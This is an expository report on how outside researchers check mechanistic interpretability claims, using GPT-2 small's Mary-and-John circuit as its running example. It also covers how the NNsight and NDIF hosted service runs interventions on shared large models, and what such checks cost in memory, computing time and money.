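# How hosted access to model internals affects which interpretability claims are checked

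## What it takes to check a claim about a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network and tries to explain how they produce its behaviour. Its findings are claims about particular models, for example that a certain component copies names, or that a model writing verse settles on a word before it starts the line. To test such a claim, researchers record the numbers the model computes, change some of them and observe the effect on the output. Conversation with the model cannot settle the claim, so whether an outsider can test it depends on who holds the model and what the holder permits.

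Peer-reviewed claims still need such tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study eventually showed that both were partly right, and that their experimental methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

### Inside a language model

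A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms activations step by step into an output. The term "model internals" covers weights, activations and gradients, which measure how much a small change to a weight or activation would alter the output.

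Most language models are transformers, which compute in layers. Each token position has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its results to. Because the components add to a shared total, researchers can split it back into separate contributions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that this is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to interpretability research. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns the tokens so far weights that add up to one, then brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The layer's other component, the multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time.

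GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in all. Researchers often study it because it is tiny by current standards.

### The claim about Mary and John

How does GPT-2 small finish the line "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"? A sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference:

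$$F = \text{Logit(Mary)} - \text{Logit(John)}$$

A positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and in a sentence with that value, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences.

Other scores for the model are lower. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the task. The two figures probably measure different things, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some third word above both. Wang and colleagues also found that the model assigned the right name an average probability of only 49%.

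"Interpretability in the Wild" claims that 26 attention heads account for most of the model's ability to pick the right name. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) use this signal to make later heads attend less to "John". Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of components that perform a task together.

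### Reading activations and changing them

Part of the evidence comes from recording alone, such as the finding that the name movers gave the correct name an average attention share of 0.59. A checker could also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. For this sentence, the probe might use the activations at the last word to predict whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point in the model, but the model may not use it. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for such experiments, therefore classes evidence without an intervention as correlational.

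An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or a weight. Ablation, the crudest kind, replaces a component's output with zeros or its average value to see which behaviors fail. Steering adds or removes a direction in the activations. For example, a researcher could average the activations over many sentences where the first name is the right answer, then subtract the average over sentences where the second name is. The researcher could then add the difference to the activations during a new run and see whether the model switches names.

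Another difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a handful of active features from a very large dictionary. They then look at the texts that activate a feature and label it, perhaps as "a name that has appeared before". The label is a hypothesis, and Lan and colleagues warn that a feature may fail to fire on some instances of the concept it supposedly represents. Anyone checking such a claim needs the autoencoder as well as the model. Researchers have published autoencoders for some open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

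Activation patching is the intervention that matters most for the Mary claim. It copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect. Here the "clean" prompt is the original sentence, and the "corrupted" prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt while overwriting the output of one head, *k*, with its saved value. The score for that head is the patched result minus the corrupted result:

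$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with } k \text{ patched}) - F(\text{corrupted run})$$

As an invented example, suppose the logits for "Mary" and "John" are 15 and 12 in the clean run, so *F* is 3. In the corrupted run they are reversed, so *F* is −3. With one head patched, the logits become 13.2 and 13.8, and *F* is −0.6. The score is −0.6 − (−3) = 2.4. Patching this head alone therefore restores 40% of the gap of 6 between the two unpatched runs.

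The score can be misleading. If a patch damaged the model so that both logits fell to 10, *F* would be 0 and the score would be 3, which is better than the score for the head that carried real information. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits too.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. If the behaviour needs two heads, restoring only one achieves nothing. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, and comparing the result with the clean baseline, tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. This test can make two heads look dispensable when either is enough on its own, because corrupting one changes nothing.

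Wang and colleagues corrupted the model's activations by replacing them with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. When they knocked out all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They found eight of these "backup" heads. Someone who ran only that experiment might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

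To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replaced every head outside it with that head's average activation. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which makes it 87% "faithful". They also reported that a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something the model uses. They did not explain the role of the multilayer perceptrons.

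### Three kinds of check

Fields differ in what they call a repeated study. The Turing Way, an online handbook of research practice, calls a result reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer, replicable if the same analysis of different data gives a similar answer, and robust if a different analysis of the same data gives a similar answer. It also notes that a set of definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery swaps "reproducible" and "replicable". In interpretability, the model roughly takes the place of the data, and the handbook's three categories still apply.

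Reproduction repeats a study on the same model, with the original or repaired code. For the Mary claim, that means running the code that Wang and colleagues released on GPT-2 small. Success shows that the reported numbers follow from the reported procedure, but it is little evidence for the interpretation, because a flawed method will give the same flawed answer when repeated. A failure is harder to interpret, because the original may contain an error or the checker may lack a setting that nobody wrote down. Makou and colleagues reproduced the main heads in 2026, though not every detail.

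Replication across models means repeating the experiment on a different model. If the result holds, the mechanism is probably not a quirk of one training run. The original claim can still be true if the replication fails, because it was only about GPT-2 small. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly influenced the answer, but some of these did not attend to the two names.

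"The same circuit" has no obvious meaning across models. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so if head 9 of layer 9 moves names in one model, it need not do so in another. Two circuits might instead match in function, in relative depth, in when they emerge during training, in how their parts connect, or in the geometry of their weights. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, with nine training runs of each size from different random starting points. Such heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their position varied much more. A replication can therefore succeed by one criterion and fail by another. When *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested the claim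 about verse on open models, the intervention produced a curve of the original shape, but no probe recovered the internal features that were supposed to explain it, and the paper concludes that reproducing the curve is not the same as finding the circuit.

Reanalysis keeps the model and makes reasonable changes to the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reanalysed the 87% figure. They varied whether the test removed whole heads or single connections between them, whether the replacement values were averages or came from another prompt, and whether the test treated token positions separately. Scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one, to above 100%, where it gives the right name a larger lead than the full model does. The variant closest to what the original claim describes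 had a median score well over 100%.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits on the same model and task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all with precedents in published code. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and each circuit yielded a standard statement about which layers matter and how widely the work is spread. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the early layers matter, and the next most common was that the late layers do. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, it drops to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. The method therefore detects something real about the model, but one analyst's circuit is weak evidence of what another analyst would find.

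A claim that survives reanalysis does not depend on one team's choices. If a claim fails, it usually needs narrower wording and may not be false. Miller and colleagues argue that different ablations test different things. Overwriting activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, while overwriting them with averages keeps that information and isolates the choice between names.

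### What the checker needs

Checking a claim requires the exact version of the model it is about and software that can read and change that model's activations. Libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight do this, but TransformerLens needs separate support for each model design. The computing power required depends on the model. Trott ran the Pythia study on a 2022 Mac laptop, but that would not work for a model thousands of times larger.

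Missing data and faulty code often make claims hard to check. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports that the original study of planning in verse gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replication had to reverse-engineer them. Mahale found that one of seven search methods in a public code library crashed on the library's own standard task. Dealing with such problems takes time, and Barez and colleagues list researchers' hours and slow iteration, alongside computing, among the main burdens of mechanistic work.

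Access to the model comes in degrees. Black-box access gives a checker the outputs only. Grey-box access adds some further signals, such as the probabilities of particular tokens. White-box access reaches activations, gradients or weights. The parts of the Mary claim fall at different levels:

| Part of the claim | What the checker must be able to do | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers "Mary" | Send prompts and read the reply | Black-box |
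| The average logit difference is 3.56 | Obtain the probabilities of both names | Grey-box |
| Name movers attend to "Mary" | Record activations | White-box |
| Name movers contribute to the answer | Overwrite activations during a run | White-box |
| Name movers copy names in general | Read the heads' weights | White-box |

Grey-box access is enough for the logit difference because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the logits.

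Black-box tests can still help check a claim about internals. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead. But they acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. Many other mechanisms would produce the same errors, so the result does not show that these 26 heads are responsible.

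GPT-2 small has received this much scrutiny because anyone can download it and run it thousands of times. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer runs, which gives them what is in the top row of the table and sometimes the next. Even with an open model, they may lack the hardware, code or time to check a claim. Which claims go untested when one of these is missing?

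## How a hosted service runs experiments inside a shared model

Someone who wants to check a claim about a large model but lacks the hardware to run it can experiment on a copy that someone else has already loaded. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers free access to such copies. They write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source library that extends PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe in *NNsight and NDIF* how the two work together. They wanted to let researchers study the internals of the largest open-weight models, because most interpretability research used much weaker ones.

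### One experiment, from laptop to server

Take the sentence about Mary and John again, this time on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Suppose a researcher suspects that by layer 60 the model has gathered, at the last word, what it needs to choose the right name. To test this, the researcher copies the layer's activation at the last word from the clean run into the corrupted run, and sees whether the logit difference turns positive. In NNsight the experiment looks roughly like this, with `mary` and `john` standing for the two names' positions in the model's vocabulary:

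```python
with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace(clean_prompt):
        copied = model.model.layers[60].output[:, -1]
    with model.trace(corrupted_prompt):
        model.model.layers[60].output[:, -1] = copied
        logits = model.lm_head.output[0, -1]
        score = (logits[mary] - logits[john]).save()
```

The researcher's laptop holds only a skeleton of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. The skeleton needs almost no memory, and none of these lines runs the model on the laptop. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight records the operations in the lines without carrying them out, which programmers call deferred execution. The record, called an intervention graph, lists the values the experiment takes from the model, the calculations it does with them and where it puts the results. NNsight can also test the operations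 on placeholders that have the right shape but no content, to catch many mistakes before sending anything.

NNsight then sends the graph as a text file to NDIF's front-end server, which forwards it to the machines that hold the model. Llama 405B is too big for any one GPU (the type of chip that runs large models), so NDIF splits the weights into shards across many GPUs. Every shard receives the whole graph but manages only its own part of the weights. The first shard gathers and stores the results, and the researcher's computer then downloads them.

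When a model is split across GPUs, a single GPU may have only part of the activation that the researcher wants to change. NDIF has documented a solution for models that run on vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The GPUs first exchange their parts so that each has the full activation. They all run the same intervention on it, then divide the result again and continue. The researcher can therefore write the experiment as if the model ran on one GPU.

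Only values marked with `.save()` are sent back, so here the researcher receives a single number and the copied activation stays on the server. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, a manual for the library, warns that if the code adds results to a list the researcher created on the laptop, that list stays empty, because the adding happens on the server. The `session` line combines both runs into one request, so they wait in the queue once, and the second run can use a value from the first without a download in between.

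### Getters, setters and the rule against cycles

A model's computation is already a graph. It has values, *V*, and operations, *A*, with arrows from each value to the operations that use it and from each operation to the value it produces. The researcher's experiment is a second, smaller graph with its own values *V′* and operations *A′*. Two sets of arrows join them:

$$\text{getters } \mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad \text{setters } \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

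A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment. A setter passes a value from the experiment to an operation in the model, replacing the value the model would have used. In the Mary experiment, reading layer 60 and the logits requires getters, while overwriting layer 60 requires a setter. Some experiments change values inside the model without reading any first. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the model then produced "lie" instead of "truth".

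The combined graph must not contain a cycle. If an intervention reads a value *v* and writes its result into an operation *a*, the model must have no path from *a* to *v*. Otherwise, *v* would depend on a result computed from *v*. For example, a researcher cannot copy layer 80's activation into layer 60 during the same run, because layer 80's activation is computed after layer 60's. The researcher has to record layer 80's activation in one run and insert it into layer 60 in another. Copying from layer 60 into layer 80 works within a single run.

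### How the design has changed

NNsight still defers the researcher's code, but it no longer turns each operation into a graph node. According to the April 2026 guide, the library captures the block's source code, compiles it and runs it in a separate worker thread alongside the model. When the code needs layer 60's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer. The code can then read or change the actual values before the model continues. The page for NDIF's *nnsight* package (version 0.8.4, 23 November 2026) also describes code that runs "interleaved with the real forward pass".

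Researchers can now use ordinary Python inside an experiment. They can write an `if` statement that depends on an activation, or print a value halfway through and read it in the job's log. In return, they have to request layers in the order the model computes them. Code that requests layer 80 and then layer 60 in the same run hangs or fails, because the model has already passed layer 60. Splitting the requests into separate blocks avoids this.

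Changes like these can alter the result when someone reruns a study's code. In the April guide, the output of a GPT-2 layer is a bundle whose first item is the activation, so `output[0][:] = 0` sets the whole activation to zero. On the November page, the output is the activation itself, so the same line would zero it only for the first prompt in the batch. Someone who ran an old script on a batch of 32 sentences could get a much weaker effect than the original study reported, with no error message. Researchers who publish code therefore need to list the versions of NNsight and its dependencies.

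### Keeping users apart

Running several users' experiments on one loaded copy of a model is called co-tenancy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe safeguards that keep one user's changes from leaking into another's results. An intervention affects only its own run and leaves the stored model unchanged, so if one user silences an attention head while another is studying it, the second user still sees the intact head. Users who want to work with the weights get a copy.

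To submit a job to NDIF, a user must first download the model's skeleton from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models. If the developer restricts access there, the same restriction applies on NDIF.

Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also lets researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster, but it attaches their code directly to the model and doesn't restrict what that code can do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that sharing a copy would be unsafe, so each Garçon user has to start a separate one. On a shared copy, a mistake in one user's code could overwrite the weights in memory, and everyone else would then be studying a damaged model without knowing it. Separate copies need much more GPU memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Llama 405B take up 810 GB, so ten copies would need 8.1 TB. Ten people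 sharing one copy would need 810 GB plus working space.

An intervention graph is safer to accept from strangers than arbitrary code because the server only carries out a list of known operations. NNsight's original design covered PyTorch's 217 basic operations. This argument is weaker for the current design because the server runs users' Python code. NDIF's technical documentation includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote jobs, so the host evidently limits what that code can load. The 2024 evaluation measured only speed, so it did not test whether these limits would stop a hostile user.

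### Supercomputers and Petals

NDIF's machines are part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, but most researchers use Delta differently. They apply for an allocation and submit jobs to a queue. The *Delta GPU* page from ACCESS, the programme through which researchers get time on such machines, lists queues that differ in how many machines a job gets and how long it may run. During a job, one researcher has exclusive use of those machines and has to load the model and adapt the experiment to the way the model is split up. The next researcher has to do both again. ACCESS charges three units per hour for each of Delta's H200 GPUs, so a machine with eight of them uses 24 units an hour, including time spent loading the model.

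Petals is a peer-to-peer system in which volunteers each load some of a model's layers, and a user's text passes through their computers in turn. The user's code stays on the user's computer, so volunteers don't have to run a stranger's program. However, to intervene in the middle of the model, the user has to fetch the activations from the network, change them and send them back.

| Arrangement | Who loads the model | Where the researcher's code runs | Main drawback |
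|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer allocation | Each researcher | On machines reserved for that researcher | Everyone repeats the loading and engineering |
| Garçon | Each user has a separate copy | Inside that copy | Memory use grows with the number of users |
| Petals | Volunteers, a few layers each | On the researcher's computer | Activations cross the network in both directions |
| NDIF | The host, once for everyone | Beside the shared copy | The host decides what is available |

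### Why the calculation should happen on the server

Why not simply have the host send researchers the activations? Llama 405B has 126 layers, and the vector that passes from one to the next contains 16,384 numbers of two bytes each. Saving one vector per layer for a single token therefore takes

$$126 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.1 \text{ MB}.$$

The recording for 100,000 tokens totals about 413 GB, while the text itself would be about half a megabyte. Downloading the recording takes nearly two hours at 60 MB per second, the speed in one of the tests below. The total would be larger if it included the separate outputs of the attention heads and everything inside the multilayer perceptrons.

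Most checks don't need the recording. Sentences like the one about Mary and John are about 15 tokens long, so 100,000 tokens make roughly 6,700 of them. If the researcher patches each layer in turn and the server computes the logit difference, the server returns 126 numbers per sentence. At four bytes each, that is 3.4 MB in total, which takes less than a tenth of a second to download. To find a steering direction, the server can average the activations over any number of sentences and return one vector per layer, or 4.1 MB in all.

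This only works if the researcher knows beforehand which number to ask for. Someone who is still exploring or is training a sparse autoencoder may want the raw activations. Activations for a billion tokens from one layer of Llama 405B would be 33 TB, and downloading them at 60 MB per second would take more than six days. NNsight can express training loops, so the autoencoder could be trained on the server instead. But that would occupy shared GPUs for a long time, and the host would have to agree to it.

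Network transfers slow Petals down even in a small experiment. A batch of 32 of these sentences has 480 tokens, and at Llama 405B's width, the activations from one layer come to 15.7 MB. Fetching and returning them takes about half a second at 60 MB per second, so doing this for all 126 layers takes more than a minute. By comparison, the 126 scores for each of the 32 sentences would fit in 16 KB.

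### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed model loading and activation patching, using a batch of 32 sentences from the Mary and John task for the patching. To check that NNsight itself was not slow, they first compared it with three other libraries on one supercomputer node with four H100 GPUs and no remote service. NNsight loaded Llama 3.1 8B in 6.0 seconds, baukit in 4.5 and pyvene in 5.7. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds, probably because it converts the weights to a standard format. Patching took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with all four.

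They then compared working on such a node with sending the experiment to an NDIF server. The models, from Meta's 2022 OPT family, ranged from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the node, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. With NDIF it was negligible, because the model was already in memory. Sending the experiment and getting the result back added roughly the same delay to the patching for every model. Remote execution was faster overall for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

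That threshold depends on how a researcher works. Someone who runs experiments all afternoon on a local copy waits for the model to load only once, while a remote user has a communication delay with every request. Bundling runs into sessions reduces the number of requests. The measured times also leave out the queue, which could be the longest wait on a busy day. On the other hand, the tests stopped at 66 billion parameters, a size that still fits on one machine. A researcher working alone with Llama 405B would have more to load and harder engineering to do, so a shared copy should help more than it did in the published tests.

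The researchers compared NDIF with Petals by running private copies of both on a server with a single A6000 GPU, connected to the user at about 60 MB per second. Without interventions, the two systems ran the model about equally fast. To keep that test fair, the researchers made NDIF send back the final activations, as Petals does, although it could have returned just the predicted token. When they patched activations, NDIF was much faster because it calculated the logit difference on the server and returned only that, while Petals had to move the activations to the user's machine and back. The gap would presumably be smaller on a faster network.

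### What the host decides

Researchers on a shared service can study only the models that the host makes available. In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* page listed four:

| Model | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Warm |

"Hot" presumably means that the model is in GPU memory and ready to use, and "warm" that the service has to load it first. The models are older ones. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The selection varies. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* page showed Llama 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also offered to load models on request, including checkpoints, which are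 copies saved partway through training. Researchers would need checkpoints to test a claim about when a mechanism appears during training. NDIF's status page has the full list of models, and an NNsight command shows which are available. NDIF doesn't host closed models, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that the developers of those models could run the same system themselves.

The hardware forces some of these choices. NDIF uses one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each. NCSA, the centre that runs the supercomputer, lists 141 GB of memory per H200 on its *Delta* page, so the large machine has 1,128 GB. Llama 405B takes up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. DeepSeek R1 would need another 671 GB even at one byte per parameter, so the machine cannot hold both, and when one person wants Llama and another wants DeepSeek, one of them has to wait. Llama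 70B is easier to keep ready because its 140 GB fit on a single A40 machine, which has 192 GB by the figures in NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*.

The host also controls who gets an account and what an experiment may do, for instance through the whitelist of Python modules. Registration is free, and NDIF's *Get Started* page describes the models as open for public use. But NDIF's *The Fabric* page limits the publicly funded computing to education and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Other researchers can install NNsight on their own machines. NDIF's server code is also public, so they could set up their own service, but they would have to supply the GPUs.

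The US National Science Foundation pays for NDIF through a grant to a team at Northeastern University in Boston, led by the computer scientist David Bau. NDIF also works with a network of 63 universities and colleges to train new users. The service is free and depends on its funding, so a check that needs Llama 405B on NDIF is possible only while the grant lasts, the machines keep running and NDIF still hosts the model.

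### Services that return only text

Several research institutions run open-weight models for their own scientists without giving access to the internals. One is Jefferson Lab, a US physics laboratory, whose *API Access to Local LLMs* guide lists four functions: showing the available models, chatting, completing a text, and turning a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The embedding comes from inside the network, but the user can't choose the layer or change the computation, and access is otherwise black-box.

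Jetstream, a cloud service for US researchers, offers a similar choice of chat models and publishes a history of its changes. Its *Inference Service Overview* records that it removed Llama 3.3 70B in May 2025, DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and Llama 4 Scout in October 2026, about 18 months after adding it. Researchers can no longer use Jetstream to repeat a study it hosted of one of these models, even if the study looked only at outputs. Because the weights are public, they could still run the model elsewhere.

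Jefferson Lab serves its models with vLLM, which normally gives no access to activations. NNsight can run interventions on top of vLLM, however, and NDIF's *Releases* (2026) notes describe a rebuilt version that works with models split across several GPUs. Software therefore isn't always the obstacle at such places. An institution that already runs a large model on vLLM could in principle open it to interpretability experiments without buying more machines, but it would have to let users' code run next to the model and take responsibility for keeping that code under control.

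## What a check costs in memory, computing time and labour

Before anyone can patch an activation, the model has to fit into GPU memory. The weights usually take up most of it:

$$\text{memory for the weights} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, the usual choice. The table divides the total among cards with 80 GB of memory each, a standard size for Nvidia's A100 and H100.

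| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Cards for the weights | Cards if every weight also has a gradient | Cards at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million) | 0.25 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 50 | 7 |

These card counts are minimums. Twenty-five cards would hold the trillion-parameter model but leave no room for a prompt. Machines usually have eight cards, so in practice the 405-billion-parameter model needs two machines and the trillion-parameter model needs four. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters feasible for labs that own such cards.

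Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion weights at a time. This saves computing time but not memory, because the next token may need different weights.

### Gradients, long texts and lower precision

Patching needs little memory beyond the weights, since the computer can discard most of a layer's results once the next layer has used them. Gradients need more, and storing one for every weight takes as much memory as the weights themselves. Most checks need gradients only for activations, which avoids storing that many, but the computer still has to keep intermediate results from every layer until it has worked backwards through the model.

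The extra memory can save a great many runs. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 attention heads, so patching them one at a time takes 16,128 runs for each pair of prompts. A gradient from the corrupted run gives an estimate for all of them at once:

$$\Delta_F(k) \approx \left(a_k^{\text{clean}} - a_k^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}$$

Here *a* is the head's output. The estimate takes two forward runs and one backward run. It assumes that *F* changes linearly with the activation, which is often wrong for large changes, so a careful checker then actually patches the most promising heads.

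Saved activations can take more memory than the model when the text is long. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and each computes a weight for every pair of tokens. For a 15-token sentence like the one about Mary and John, storing these weights takes less than half a megabyte. For a text of 8,192 tokens, it takes 137 GB, more than eight times the size of the model.

Lower precision shrinks the weights, but it also changes every activation slightly, so a check on a compressed copy is strictly a check of a different model. Going from 32 bits to 16 seems harmless. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the sparse autoencoders in *Llama Scope* on 16-bit activations, citing a comparison in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) in which the two precisions performed about equally well. That result doesn't carry over to 8 or 4 bits, where the rounding is much coarser. A strong preference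 for "Mary" over "John" would probably still be detectable, but a small contribution from a single head or a feature that barely activates might not be. A checker who only has enough memory for the compressed copy could estimate the distortion, at least roughly, by running the same experiment at both precisions on a smaller model from the same family.

### Paying for computing time

In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 rental transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). That month, the provider Massed Compute charged $2.73 per hour for an H100 and $1.35 for the older A100 (Mills, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, 2026). H100 prices were rising again in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

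Few teams publish the computing resources they used for a check. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) did so in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, which repeats a 2024 study of how models come to output either a learned fact or a false statement from the prompt. They used a single H100 GPU to run the experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, the models in the original study, and then on Llama 3.1 8B.

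| Part of the work | Hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final results | 57 | $156 | $201 |
| Tests and failed runs | 40.5 | $111 | $143 |
| Total | 97.5 | $267 | $344 |

Their energy estimate uses a longer total, 129 hours, taken from the computing centre's records, and they don't explain the difference. Pricing those hours instead gives $354 to $455, so the check cost a few hundred dollars either way. It might have cost less on a cheaper card, because the team found that the main bottleneck was the CPU, the machine's ordinary processor, which means the GPU was often idle. If an A100 had taken the same 97.5 hours, the bill would have been $132.

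How does this grow with the model? As a rule of thumb, a forward run takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Suppose a checker patches every head of Llama 405B, one at a time, in 1,000 pairs of 15-token sentences:

$$2 \times 405 \times 10^9 \times 15 \times 16{,}128 \times 1{,}000 \approx 2 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

An H100 at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the job takes 136 GPU-hours and costs about $373. At that speed, the same sweep over GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take a second or two, though the model is too small for the card to reach that speed.

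An exhaustive search of one of the largest open-weight models is inexpensive at $373, but the checker has to rent all the GPUs for as long as the model stays loaded, including while reading results and fixing bugs. Two machines with eight H100s each cost about $44 an hour in total. If tests and failed runs took 40.5 hours, as they did for Dotsinski and colleagues, they alone would cost $1,775, or about $3,550 for a trillion-parameter model on four machines.

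### Sparse autoencoders that others have already trained

Checking a claim about features also requires a sparse autoencoder for the layer in question. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that an autoencoder with 131,000 features processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, training on eight billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, takes about a day.

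Preparing the activations is harder. Gemma 2 9B passes 3,584 numbers from layer to layer for each token. At four bytes per number, storing the activations for eight billion tokens takes about 115 TB for one place in one layer. The disks had to deliver more than a gigabyte per second to keep the chips supplied.

A single layer is also rarely enough, because tracing a mechanism requires autoencoders for every layer it passes through. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained a collection of them, published as Gemma Scope. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions that allow different numbers of active features. The team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (one pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes) and used more than 20% of the computing OpenAI needed to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the figure at about 15% of the computing for training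 Gemma 2 9B. Both comparisons give around 6 × 10²² operations. On rented H100s, at the speed assumed above, that would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost about $120,000. This estimate excludes storage and salaries, and it is somewhat low because the team worked at 32-bit precision, which is slower.

Other groups have since covered more models. Some of the collections also include transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a multilayer perceptron's output from its input.

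| Collection | Models | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Three places in every layer of the two smaller models |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Four places in all 32 layers, at two dictionary sizes |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion | Three places in every layer, plus transcoders |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion | The residual stream in every layer |

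Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. Some of its tools follow features across several layers. These need much more memory and computation because, in the simplest design, every layer's features connect to every later layer, so doubling the number of layers quadruples the parameters. The team trained the version that spans all layers only for the two smallest models.

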